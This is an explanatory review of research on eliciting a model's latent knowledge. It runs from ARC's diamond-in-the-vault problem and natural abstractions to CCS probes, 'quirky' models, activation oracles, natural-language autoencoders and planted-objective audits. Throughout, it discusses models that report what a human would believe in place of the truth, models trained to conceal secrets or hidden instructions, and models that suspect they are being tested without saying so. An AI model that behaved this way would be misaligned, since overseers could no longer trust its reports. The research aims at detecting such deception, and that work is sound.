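Christiano and colleagues decided which errors matter by considering the history behind an observation. Someone who sees happy people on camera assumes that these people have had enough to eat, that nothing has harmed them, and that a working camera recorded them. The same footage could come from a camera pointed at a moving picture, from automata, or from actors. In those cases the footage could have shown almost anything, and it looks normal only because someone made it look normal. A narrow reporter must distinguish the ordinary history from all of these, but it doesn't have to explain what happened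 instead.

Suppose a person sits on a chair at 7:05 and sees it again at 7:06, while the AI's world model contains only fields that change constantly. The AI should still say that it is the same chair, because that is the person's explanation for why it looks the same. If someone replaced the chair piece by piece during that minute, people could argue about whether it is the same chair, but it would be clearly false to say that it looks the same because nothing happened to it.

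The test can apply even to a mistaken concept. For example, people might blame flu on miasma, or bad air, while the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that people attribute to miasma. But it shouldn't say so if a terrorist poisoned everyone on the guest list. Christiano and colleagues wouldn't reject a training method over such a case, because the theory of miasma is too vague to give many clear answers.

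Their last example is an AI that has to put a strawberry on a plate. If it builds the strawberry from scratch, nobody can say exactly which arrangements of atoms would count as a strawberry, but the owner can ask where the object came from. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from the seed of another plant, and so on back to plants that existed before the AI did anything unusual. The built one has no such history, and the reporter must not claim that it does. Yudkowsky's definition of diamond, by contrast, depends only on how the atoms are bonded. However, an owner who accepts only familiar histories would also reject a perfectly good strawberry with an unfamiliar history.

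Model splintering is the separate problem of extending a goal to situations where the old concepts no longer give clear answers. It starts from a partial translation that already handles the clear cases. Christiano and colleagues described it as, in some sense, the "other half" of ontology identification, and deliberately left it out.

### Steering with narrow answers

People can't judge how good the distant future will be from narrow answers directly, so Christiano and colleagues sketched an indirect way to use them. A person considers possible versions of themselves a day from now and asks the AI what has happened to each. If one has eaten and another has missed a meal, the person will probably prefer to leave further decisions to the one who has eaten. That version chooses a later one in the same way, and the AI predicts what each would say. After many steps, the last version chosen judges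 the action the AI is considering today.

Each choice concerns familiar things such as food and safety, but people late in the chain may understand matters that nobody understands now. Small mistakes could also add up. Christiano and colleagues replied that people already take this risk, since what they do each day affects who they become. The sketch also assumes that an AI can keep people safe with fairly few resources while it competes with other AIs for influence.

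Manipulation is harder to handle. Suppose a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips shows someone a ten-second advertisement, and five years later that person decides to devote their life to making paperclips. Narrow questions wouldn't reveal anything wrong at any point. The proposed remedy is to compare the outcomes of many advertisements that the person would have been equally willing to watch. In nearly all of those outcomes the person doesn't care about paperclips, so the AI should discount the one in which they do.

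But the unusual outcome isn't always the wrong one. If most mixtures of gases would slowly drive people mad, the typical verdict across possible atmospheres would come from mad people, and the verdict of people breathing ordinary air would be the exception. Christiano and colleagues would therefore also give extra weight to conditions like those in which people evolved. They weren't sure whether an AI could answer questions about so many hypothetical worlds. If an unknown process changes the owner, any protection comes from a proposal much less developed than the rest of the document.

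### Whether a safe extrapolator would have to be perfect

Narrow elicitation assumes that a reporter can generalize beyond its training examples while staying within the clear cases. A response to ARC's request for feedback argued that no automatic method could guarantee this from a narrow set of examples.

The argument starts with a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the diamond in the vault?", and a set C of cases in which it has a true answer. Some of these cases form an easy set E, which people can recognise and answer perfectly. An automated ontology identifier takes labelled cases from E, together with a suitable predictor, and produces a reporter with two guarantees:

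- Safety: it never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", although it may answer "no" when the truth is "yes".
- Generalisation: it answers "yes" in at least one case outside E.

A predictor is suitable if some simple function of its internal computation would meet both guarantees.

Because every "yes" is correct, people can add the new cases to E. They can then train another predictor, perhaps on data from different sensors, and run the identifier again. This can continue as long as there are cases outside E and a suitable predictor exists. If one always exists, the process can stop only when E = C, where the combined reporters answer every case correctly. The proposers didn't prove that the process would reach that point.

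They found this conclusion hard to believe, because extending a concept to new cases seems to depend on what people want the concept for. For example, the organisers of a paragliding event had to distinguish licensed pilots from unlicensed ones, and then a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without the required licence. The organisers could reasonably have adjusted the categories in more than one way, and they chose according to their goals. Labels for simple factual questions contain no information about such goals, so a perfect extrapolator must have got it from somewhere else. An identifier that stopped before the doubtful cases would need the same information to stop in the right place. The proposers concluded that providing both guarantees was probably impossible, but acknowledged they had no formal proof.

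One reply was that endless improvement need not lead to perfection. Suppose a classifier can tell whether an essay is about astrology, but only for simple essays of up to 100,000 characters. If it learns to ignore one more blank space at the end in each round, it can keep handling new essays without learning anything more about astrology. The proposers agreed and suggested requiring each round to settle a fixed share of the remaining cases. At 10% a round, about half a percent of the original cases would remain after 50 rounds.

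Other readers attacked the requirement that a "yes" is never wrong. One imagined a system with 20 switches and therefore 2²⁰ settings, half of them safe. If the identifier is wrong once in 1,024 decisions and adds one setting per round, the chance that it adds all the safe settings without a mistake is about 10⁻²²³. The proposers suggested accepting a case only if several reporters, each trained with a different kind of sensor, agreed on it. But reporters that learn from the same world and the same labels can make the same mistakes, and then their agreement adds little evidence.

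Readers also pointed out that repeated rounds can't create information that the original data lacked. The proposers answered that the rounds might only be a slow way of working out what the data already implied. That is possible, but it doesn't settle how much easy labels imply about hard cases.

The most convincing reply is that the worry about values comes from cases that the set C should have excluded. C at first excludes cases without a true answer, such as a diamond that someone has ground to dust, and cases like the foreign pilot should have been excluded for the same reason. If C contains only clear cases, a reporter can be right about all of them without knowing anyone's goals. If it also contains doubtful cases, there was never much reason to think that a suitable predictor would always exist. A commenter added that the reporter could answer "ambiguous" in doubtful cases, and a planner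 could then look for plans that get a clear "yes".

The proposers still wanted to know how a system would identify a doubtful case. If a plan turns the diamond into its exact mirror image, atom by atom, the owner loses nothing. But if a surgical robot does the same to a dog, the animal seems healthy and soon starves, because its body can't use any food on Earth. People who had never heard of mirror-image molecules wouldn't think to ask about them. To treat the diamond as a clear case and the dog as a doubtful one, the system would apparently need information about what people value in each.

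The test based on histories offers a partial answer. The dog's owner expects an operation on a leg to leave the rest of the dog as it was. A narrow reporter would have to answer that the operation had not done this, and that the diamond had not simply stayed where it was. It could flag both cases without information about anyone's values, and the owner could investigate, though the alarm about the diamond would be false. A human concept may therefore have no complete set of instances in a foreign ontology, but a system that only has to keep things safe may not need one.

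### How different the ontologies are likely to be

False alarms matter less if doubtful cases are rare, which depends partly on how closely the model's concepts match human ones. Christiano and colleagues mostly feared models that use patterns people have no words for. They could imagine a model that predicts society from alien principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes or wants. They were less worried about a model that had discovered deeper physics, because people could probably trace how the new objects make up the familiar ones. They considered more optimistic views plausible too, and thought nobody knew enough to be confident.

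John Wentworth started from the human side in *The Pointers Problem*. People care about things in their own world models that they don't observe directly, such as whether a friend is happy. Wentworth asked which functions of which variables in the environment, or in another world model, correspond to those things. There may be none, as with the nonexistent sister in Pärnpuu's example. Christiano and colleagues regarded the pointers problem as essentially the same as ontology identification.

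Wentworth also proposed a reason to expect that the functions usually exist. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that the structure of the world favours certain high-level concepts, so many different minds that learn to predict the world will use roughly the same ones. If this is right, a learned model will probably contain something close to "diamond", and the remaining task is to find it.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem makes part of this idea precise. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's exactly when it is a "natural latent", meaning that it explains the whole connection between X₁ and X₂ (mediation) and that either observation alone reveals it (redundancy).

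Suppose X₁ and X₂ are close-up photographs of different parts of a bicycle, which is equally likely to be red or blue. Each photograph has a 50% chance of showing a speck of dust, independently of the other. The bicycle's colour is a natural latent because it explains why the photographs match and either one reveals it. Alice uses the colour as her latent. Bob might use both the colour and the dust in the first photograph, but Alice's latent is still a function of his, since he can ignore the dust.

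If Alice's latent had combined the colour and the first speck, it would still have met the mediation condition. But Bob could have used the colour alone, and his latent would not have shown whether there was any dust. He could not have left out the colour, because any latent that fully explains the connection between the two photographs must reflect everything they have in common.

Wentworth and Lorell calculated how much a translation can lose when a concept meets the conditions only approximately. In their example, Carol has a coin with an unknown bias, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and repeats the experiment. Someone who saw only the second batch could nearly always tell which side came up more often in the first, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits (a fair coin flip has one bit). By the theorem,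 anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

Wentworth and Lorell also gave an informal reason to expect learned systems to use natural latents. A natural latent contains the least information needed to fully explain the connection between the observations, so a system with limited capacity has reason to keep it. It also contains everything that each observation reveals on its own, so it is useful to a system that must keep working when one input fails.

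The theorem is less reassuring about the vault because it assumes that both agents make the same predictions. A predictor that forecasts better than people must disagree with them somewhere, most likely where it knows something they don't. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists, not that it is simple, so a human simulator could still be simpler than an honest reporter even if every human concept were natural. Wentworth and Lorell noted that two agents would still have to find out which words refer to which latents.

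### Evidence that models share human concepts

Wentworth and Lorell thought the evidence already showed a high degree of convergence in practice. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they hadn't already singled out most of the things a word might mean. Cunningham and colleagues (2023) found interpretable features inside language models. Engineers have also merged separately trained networks into working models. Huh and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that modern networks are converging on common internal representations.

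These comparisons could miss concepts that only the networks have. *Asking without Telling* (2020) describes a way to look for categories without specifying them in advance. The researchers trained a classifier to answer a yes-or-no question from a language model's internals by first sorting the inputs into subclasses that it learned during training. In BERT and ELMo, two early language models, this produced stable categories. Some matched familiar ones, such as whether a name refers to a person. Others made distinctions that linguists' standard labels don't, such as between large and small numbers.

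The extra categories show that a network doesn't just reproduce textbook labels, but they are hardly alien, since anyone can understand the difference between large and small numbers. A category that people had no words for would have been much harder to recognise in the results. The same difficulty affects any search that relies on a person to say what a feature means, so a long list of recognisable features doesn't show how much of the network remains unexplained. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues observed that some of the structure inside large language models was recognisable to people but much of it was not. They thought models might become harder to understand as they surpassed human abilities.

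Shared training data could also account for some of the agreement. Human writing and photographs reflect how people describe and frame the world, so networks trained on them might acquire human concepts even if nothing in nature favoured those concepts. The reason for the agreement makes little difference to someone who wants to find "diamond" inside such a model. It matters more for a model that learns mainly from its own experiments, or from sensor data that no person has described.

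## Reading a model's knowledge from its activations

A language model that learned from human writing probably represents many things that people have words for, so it is a good place to look for knowledge that a model has but doesn't state. Since 2022 researchers have tried to read such knowledge from activations, at first with small probes and later with language models. Nearly all their experiments use facts they already know, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether a reading was correct.

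### Answers that don't contradict each other

In the 2021 problem, a reporter trained on people's labels may learn what people would say. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without the labels, using a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS).

The method starts with a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" The researchers write the question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the model's activations at the end of each text. They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that a probe can't just detect the last word. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations, is then used to produce two probabilities, p⁺ that "Yes" is the right answer and p⁻ that "No" is.

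Nobody tells the probe which text is true. Training adjusts its weights to minimise the average, over all the questions, of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small if at least one of them is close to zero. Here are the terms for five possible readings of the question about cats:

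| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows that consistency isn't enough, since a probe could satisfy it by always answering 0.5. The third row shows that confidence isn't enough either. The last two rows tie, so a probe that gets every answer backwards meets both conditions as well as one that gets every answer right. Burns and colleagues scored each probe's answers both as given and reversed, then kept the better result. This required labels, though they also described a way to choose without them in principle.

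"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) on six models and 10 sets of questions. The averages exclude one model that had already trained on most of the questions. Across the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 62.8%, or 67.2% after an adjustment that made each model give both answers equally often. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS missed.

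The more relevant test for latent knowledge used prompts that began with several wrongly answered questions. The wrong answers had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. It looks as though the model had the right answers and stopped giving them, though the cause may have been the unusual prompt rather than the falsehoods, because Burns and colleagues noticed that beginning with correct answers had much the same effect. They did not test a model that was actively lying, because they knew of no way to set up such a test.

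They saw their work as an empirical approach to the worst-case problem that Christiano and colleagues had posed in theory. In the worst case, the CCS loss can't separate a human simulator from the direct translator. A person who sees a perfect picture of the diamond is sure that "the diamond is there" is true and "the diamond is gone" is false, so a human simulator's answers give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0. The loss is then zero, as it is for the direct translator. Training without labels removes one reason to favor the human simulator but doesn't add a reason to favor honesty.

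### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the weakness is general. Any feature that divides the questions into two groups, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, gives a probe with zero total loss. The probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for the first group and the reverse for the second, so every question falls in one of the last two rows of the table. They also proved, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, that any probe can be changed to give any other set of answers without changing its loss.

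Training may still not find such a probe, because a linear probe may be unable to compute the feature and some features are easier to find than others. So the researchers ran experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. In the first, the question was whether a film review was positive or negative, and they added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Without the extra words, CCS and two simpler methods that look for clusters in the activations all did well. With them, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. The simpler methods sorted the prompts by their last word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly. A probe trained on correct labels still worked, so the model still represented the tone of the review, though less prominently.

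In a less artificial experiment, each prompt included a character called Alice's opinion of the review, and the unsupervised probes predicted her opinion. In another, the prompt never gave her opinion on the question being asked, but earlier examples showed that she answers wrongly about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. The CCS probes differed from one another only in their random starting weights, yet nearly half matched her wrong answers about companies. The simpler methods mostly did not, though their activations also showed signs of grouping by Alice's view.

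This comes close to producing a human simulator by accident. Farquhar and colleagues interpreted the explicit-opinion experiment cautiously, because the probe may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared once or twice in the prompt. Their broader argument, which doesn't depend on that result, is that representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs is about as consistent as the model's own.

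Burns had suggested that only a few of a model's features would look like truth, few enough that people could list them and pick out the right one, but Farquhar and colleagues expected many. Even with a short list, someone would have to choose between the feature for what is true and the feature for what a person would believe, and these agree on every question that a person can check.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to repair CCS by changing the step that subtracts averages. It accepted the objection that after this step removes the most prominent difference between the texts, the next most prominent may still not be knowledge. The change seems useful for the bananas and sheds example. It's harder to see how it would help with the Alice example, because a model's representation of someone's beliefs isn't a superficial feature of the text.

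### A model that errs for Bob

The experiments so far lacked a model that had learned the correct answer but reliably gave a different one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 models. Each answers correctly if the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes a systematic mistake if it contains "Bob". In the addition problems, for instance, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum when its first digit is one too high, so it agrees that 25 + 31 = 66 and rejects 56.

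The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer is the same as what the model is about to output. A probe that reports either one would fit the training data perfectly. The researchers then tested the probes on Bob's prompts, where the two differ.

They measured each probe by the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained on Bob's own answers set the low reference point, and a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts set the high one. The best method closed 89% of the gap between the two.

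A stricter version used only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions for training and the hardest quarter of Bob's for the test. The reference points were then 0.53 and 0.87, and the best probe scored 0.79, which closed about 75% of the gap. So a probe that had seen only easy questions and correct answers could usually recover the truth on hard questions while the model was giving wrong answers. This probe was trained with ordinary supervision on the paired "yes" and "no" texts that CCS uses. CCS itself closed 54% of the gap, and only 15% when it trained on all the questions, including the hard ones. The 15% was a poor result because unsupervised methods are meant to make use of questions nobody can label.

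Probes on the middle layers tended to give the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes gave the answer the model would output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well as at its best layer, which requires only labels from Alice's prompts. They also noted, as an advantage of CCS, that its probes rarely reproduced the model's errors.

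When the researchers varied the wording of the prompts for one model, the share that CCS recovered fell from 67% to −1%, while the best supervised method fell only from 87% to 83%. In several of the question sets, the prompt asks whether Bob *thinks* that a city is the capital of a region, so a model that gives Bob's mistaken answer is arguably answering truthfully.

A more basic limit of the design, for the 2021 problem, is that Alice is never wrong. A probe that reports what Alice would say therefore agrees with a probe that reports the truth on every question, easy or hard. The experiment can distinguish what a model knows from what it outputs, but it can't distinguish a direct translator from a simulator of a well-informed person. That would require Alice's labels to be right on the easy questions and predictably wrong on the hard ones. The experiment also involves no ontology mismatch,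 because the researchers and the models' training texts already describe sums, cities and film reviews in the same terms.

Mallen and colleagues also used the activations to flag suspicious answers without saying what the right answer was, an approach called anomaly detection.

### Models that answer questions about activations

A probe answers only the question it was trained for, but the reporter Christiano and colleagues imagined would answer any question asked in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained several models of roughly that kind in *Activation Oracles*, building on a 2024 method called LatentQA.

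An activation oracle is a copy of the model it examines, with a small set of additional trained weights. The researchers run the original model on some text and record activations from one of its layers. They then give the oracle a prompt with a row of placeholder symbols and a question, and add the recorded activations to the oracle's own at the placeholders:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

Here h is the oracle's activation at a placeholder and v is the recorded activation. The formula rescales v to the length of h without changing its direction. If h has length 50 and v has length 200, the oracle receives v shrunk to a quarter of its size. This lets the oracle accept activations from different layers, or the difference between two sets of activations, without separate adjustments.

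Training used about a million examples of three types. In the first, a model has hidden instructions, such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about them. In the second, the oracle answers yes-or-no questions about a text, including whether a statement is true. In the third, it predicts the words just before or after the place the activations came from, which needs no labels because the text contains the answer. Training took 10 hours on one graphics processor for a model with eight billion parameters.

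As with the reporter in the vault, the oracle was trained only on answers the researchers could look up. This leaves open what the oracle does with activations that contain something the text doesn't show.

### Secrets that a model was trained to keep

Karvonen and colleagues used three kinds of model from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a project that trained models to use a piece of information without revealing it.

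The first kind plays the game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The second answers personal questions as if the user were a man, or as if the user were a woman, but denies knowing the user's gender. The third receives an extra instruction written in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text, and follows it without admitting to it. The oracle was trained only on activations from the original models, not from models with secrets.

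The researchers collected activations while the model gave harmless replies to questions about its secret, and asked the oracle one direct question. The oracle named the Taboo word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. For the encoded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracle was also better than earlier methods of this kind at reporting the user's sex.

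The oracle compares less well with methods that don't use the model's internals. The strongest of these had the model write the user's side of the conversation, starting from words such as "The secret is". A model trained to keep a secret from the user may reveal it when it speaks as the user. The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three tasks, but the method did better on the third, where looking inside the model was therefore unnecessary. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* adds that a reader can sometimes guess the Taboo word from the hints. The user's sex is harder to guess, because the replies usually look ordinary. The claim by Karvonen and colleagues that no secret could be recovered from the prompt alone seems too strong for the encoded instruction, since anyone who recognises Base64 can easily decode it.

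Still, these tests rule out the simplest kind of human simulator, because an oracle that reported only what a person would conclude from a harmless reply would not answer "moon". Training on questions with visible answers produced an oracle that sometimes reports things no one could know from the text. The 2021 problem requires this type of generalisation, but 21% is far from a reporter that never gives an answer it knows to be wrong.

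The tests were also easier than the vault because no part of the training rewarded the oracle for repeating a false belief, and nobody planted evidence to deceive it. In the hard case from 2021, the person looking at the picture has a definite but mistaken answer, and a reporter can score well by giving that answer. In these tests a person would have no answer, so the oracle had no mistake to copy. The secrets were a word, a person's sex and an instruction in English, which a model trained on human text represents in nearly the terms people use.

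In a further experiment, which used knowledge that wasn't secret, the researchers invented 100 people, gave each a favourite food, sport, drink and so on, and trained models on their biographies. They then ran the model on "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for this person's favourite food. The oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training, and the one for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The text doesn't contain the answer, so some of the information must have come from the activations. But the open models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly.

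### Rebuilt text and confident guesses

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried the published oracles on tasks closer to safety work. Their paper, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, reports that the oracles showed some promise on tasks similar to those they were trained on but were of little use on the rest. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, reports that the oracles gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and confidently made up details when pressed for them.

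It also attributes many apparent successes to what it calls text inversion. Much of an oracle's training consists of predicting nearby words, so it can reconstruct the text that the activations came from and answer from that. Suppose someone asks whether the diamond is safe. The oracle recovers the sentence "the camera shows the diamond on its pedestal" and answers yes. It has used the activations only to find out what was visible and then reasoned about that evidence as a person would, which makes it very close to a human simulator. The oracle is also a capable language model, so it may answer from its own general knowledge and make little use of the activations.

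In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) redesigned the training to make text inversion less useful. They had another language model split the target model's written reasoning into two parts and write a question about the second part. The question had to be one that the text of the first part would not answer, but that the activations during the first part plausibly might. For example, halfway through a proof, the question could be what the model is about to try next.

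With this and some smaller changes, the score on their set of tests rose from 0.244 to 0.435, on a scale where guessing scores zero. At first, the new questions led the oracle to invent more details, because specific claims gave it more chances to be wrong. Its score for avoiding inventions then rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, and its score for being specific rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low.

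They also found that some of the earlier criticism had been too harsh. The oracles for one family of models tend to answer "No" to everything, which gave 50% accuracy, or chance, on a test of whether a model was flattering its user. Comparing how strongly the oracle leaned towards "Yes" in different cases gave 0.83 on the measure that Mallen and colleagues used, so the oracle had picked up information that its answers did not show. On another test, which asked why a model was about to change its mind, the oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with a single set of activations and 2.10 with the last 50. Only the second score was higher than that of a model that read just the text.

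An oracle's made-up answers are easier to catch when it answers several times. On the Taboo task, an oracle that received the activations of one token, a short piece of text, was right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues then drew 10 answers for each case and kept only the cases in which at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the cases, and the agreed word was right in 94.3% of them. The method gives no answer for the other 80.6%.

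That filters out random guesses well, but it wouldn't remove a mistake that the oracle makes every time. A human simulator would repeat its mistake about a hidden theft, because it relies on evidence that always points the same way.

Oracles given additional training on specific tasks never outperformed a simple linear probe, so a probe is probably the better choice for someone with one question and enough labels. In many settings, one can also learn as much by reading the model's written reasoning. Bauer and colleagues expected oracles to be most useful for open questions about computation that a model never writes down.

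An oracle's failure to mention something is also hard to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether the activations represent a concept from whether the oracle can put that concept into words when asked. It deals with oracles that have gaps for particular concepts after further training. If such an oracle doesn't mention a screen in front of the camera, the activations it received may still represent the screen.

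### Descriptions that another model can decode

Oracles learn from questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that requirement by using two models. The verbaliser receives an activation vector and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor tries to recover the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close to the original vector and improves the reconstructor at the same time.

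The measure of success is the share of variance explained,

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean).

The share of variance explained is 0 for guessing the mean and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Both models first learned from text summaries written by another language model, which raised the share to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

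The two models could develop a code that people misread, which was ARC's objection to similar entries in its prize contest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their objective requires a description to be readable or related to what the activation represents. In practice, the initial training on summaries and a penalty for drifting from ordinary text kept the descriptions readable. This result covers only these models and this amount of training, and much longer training might produce a code that reads like an ordinary description.

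The descriptions contain false details, although the general theme is usually right. For example, if a text mentions a dynasty, the description may name a king who doesn't appear in the text. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more often true.

The best evidence for the method comes from a case where nobody had planted the answer. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixed on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. One message mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. The researchers then searched the training data and found prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated replies. This confirmed the descriptions independently, much as looking behind the screen would confirm a report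 about the diamond.

The researchers also tested a description by changing it. Claude was completing a rhyme for "grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of the line indicated that it planned to use "rabbit". The researchers replaced the references to rabbits with mice, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model changed its ending, most often to "mouse" or "house". So the description captured something that affects what the model writes, at least in many cases.

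A model's suspicion that it is being tested is harder to check. Anthropic's researchers used the descriptions to look for cases where Claude seemed to believe this without saying so. They say they have no ground truth, because nobody can observe the belief, so they checked that descriptions of this suspicion were more common in test conversations than in real ones, and less common after they rewrote the tests to be more realistic.

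Both checks came out as expected, but they don't show whether the suspicion in the descriptions is Claude's or the verbaliser's. An artificial conversation looks artificial to anyone who reads it, so a verbaliser that reconstructed the conversation and added that it looked like a test would pass the same checks, whatever Claude represented. A more informative check would use a conversation that looks like a test to a human reader but that Claude has some separate reason to consider real, or the reverse.

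*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an activation oracle to test whether a model built for such studies believes it is in "evaluation" or "deployment". The researchers ask the oracle twice, swapping the order of the two words to cancel its known bias toward the word that comes last. The oracle's answer could still reflect its own classification of the conversation rather than the model's belief.

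### Audits with a planted objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues introduced audits in which researchers plant an objective in a model, so they know what an investigator ought to find. The researchers train the model to have a behaviour or piece of knowledge that it won't reveal when asked ordinary questions, then compare tools by how well they help an investigator uncover it.

Karvonen and colleagues tried a version with six models that they had trained to give risky advice, each about money, extreme sports or health. Half of the training data was ordinary conversation, so most of the models behaved normally on other subjects. For each prompt, the oracle received the difference between the activations of the altered model and those of the original, and described it. An AI agent, acting as the investigator, used these descriptions to write a hypothesis about how the model had changed.

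The agent averaged 2 points out of 5, the same as with an earlier tool that needed about 100 trial runs to adjust for each model. Investigators without access to the models' internals did slightly worse. A score of 2 means the investigator identified the subject, such as risky finance. Higher scores require noticing that something is wrong with the model more generally. Only one of the six models had such a general problem, so 2 may have been close to the best possible score for the others.

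Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the deliberately misaligned model that Marks and colleagues had built. Their agents found the root cause of its behaviour more often with the written descriptions than with the other tools tested, and could do so without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned. Earlier investigators had depended on that data. A planted objective leaves plain traces in the texts used to train it into the model, so someone who searches them may find the objective without learning anything from the activations.

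These audits are harder than asking for a secret word because the investigator doesn't know what kind of thing to look for. But a person had to think of each objective before planting it. If training gave a model an aim that no person had thought of, the closest English description could be misleading, and researchers would have no known answer to check it against.

In the oracle experiments, researchers could also train the oracle from the original model. A developer who suspects that an aim arose early in training may have no earlier version that is both free of the aim and capable enough to serve as the oracle. An oracle trained from the suspect model might already have the aim in its starting weights.

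### What a model is ready to say

Oracles and verbalisers need their own training, so their mistakes can come from that training as well as from the model they examine. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic took a different approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asking which of its internal representations a model could put into words.

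Their tool is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures how an activation affects what the model eventually says, averaged over many contexts. If a small increase along some direction makes the model more likely to say "screen" later on, in most of the contexts the researchers try, the lens maps that direction to "screen", even in a conversation where the model never says the word.

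The researchers use the name J-space for the set of representations that the lens picks out. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place it in a band of the model's middle layers, where Mallen and colleagues' probes had also worked best. The name "workspace" comes from a theory that a small part of what the human brain processes becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the rest stays automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the automatic part with the circuits that adjust a reader's posture, which the reader can't observe or describe. Dehaene and Naccache discussed the work with Lindsey while it was in progress, and the researchers changed the report partly in response to their questions.

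The lens is attractive for the 2021 problem because it takes its vocabulary from the model's own use of words and doesn't need people to label answers. Unlike confession training, it also doesn't require the model to be honest, because it can detect a word that the model is ready to use but doesn't output.

A model can be ready to say something without believing it. To predict what a guard would report, a model might represent "the diamond is safe" in a form it could easily put into words, and represent the theft in the same way. The lens could then show both "safe" and "stolen" without showing which described the vault. A researcher would have to work out how the model uses each representation, for example by changing one and checking which predictions change.

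The division into two parts also makes the worry about ontology mismatch more precise. If a model's knowledge of the theft is in the J-space, reading it may not be very hard. But a predictor trained only on camera footage never has to produce words, so it would have no such space to read. Even in a language model, the knowledge might be in the automatic part, where it affects the forecast without ever becoming available as words. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, written descriptions left between 20% and 40% of the variance unexplained, and that share might include some knowledge of this kind. It might also be mostly noise, or details that a longer description would have covered. Its size is a poor guide to its importance, since whether the diamond is there could be a very small part of what a model represents about a room.

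## Checking the reasons behind a model's output

To read a fact out of a model, someone has to find the fact and put it into words, but some researchers have set a less demanding goal. An overseer who can't tell where the diamond is might still be able to tell that the camera shows it for an unusual reason, or that the computation behind a plan contains something unacceptable.

### Looking for unacceptable computation

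Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) develops a proposal by Christiano. In ordinary adversarial training, a second system, the adversary, searches for inputs on which a model behaves badly, and training penalises the model for that behaviour. Nobody can write out a future situation in complete detail, so Christiano relaxed the adversary's job to describing a kind of situation. The overseer then judges how the model would behave in such a situation.

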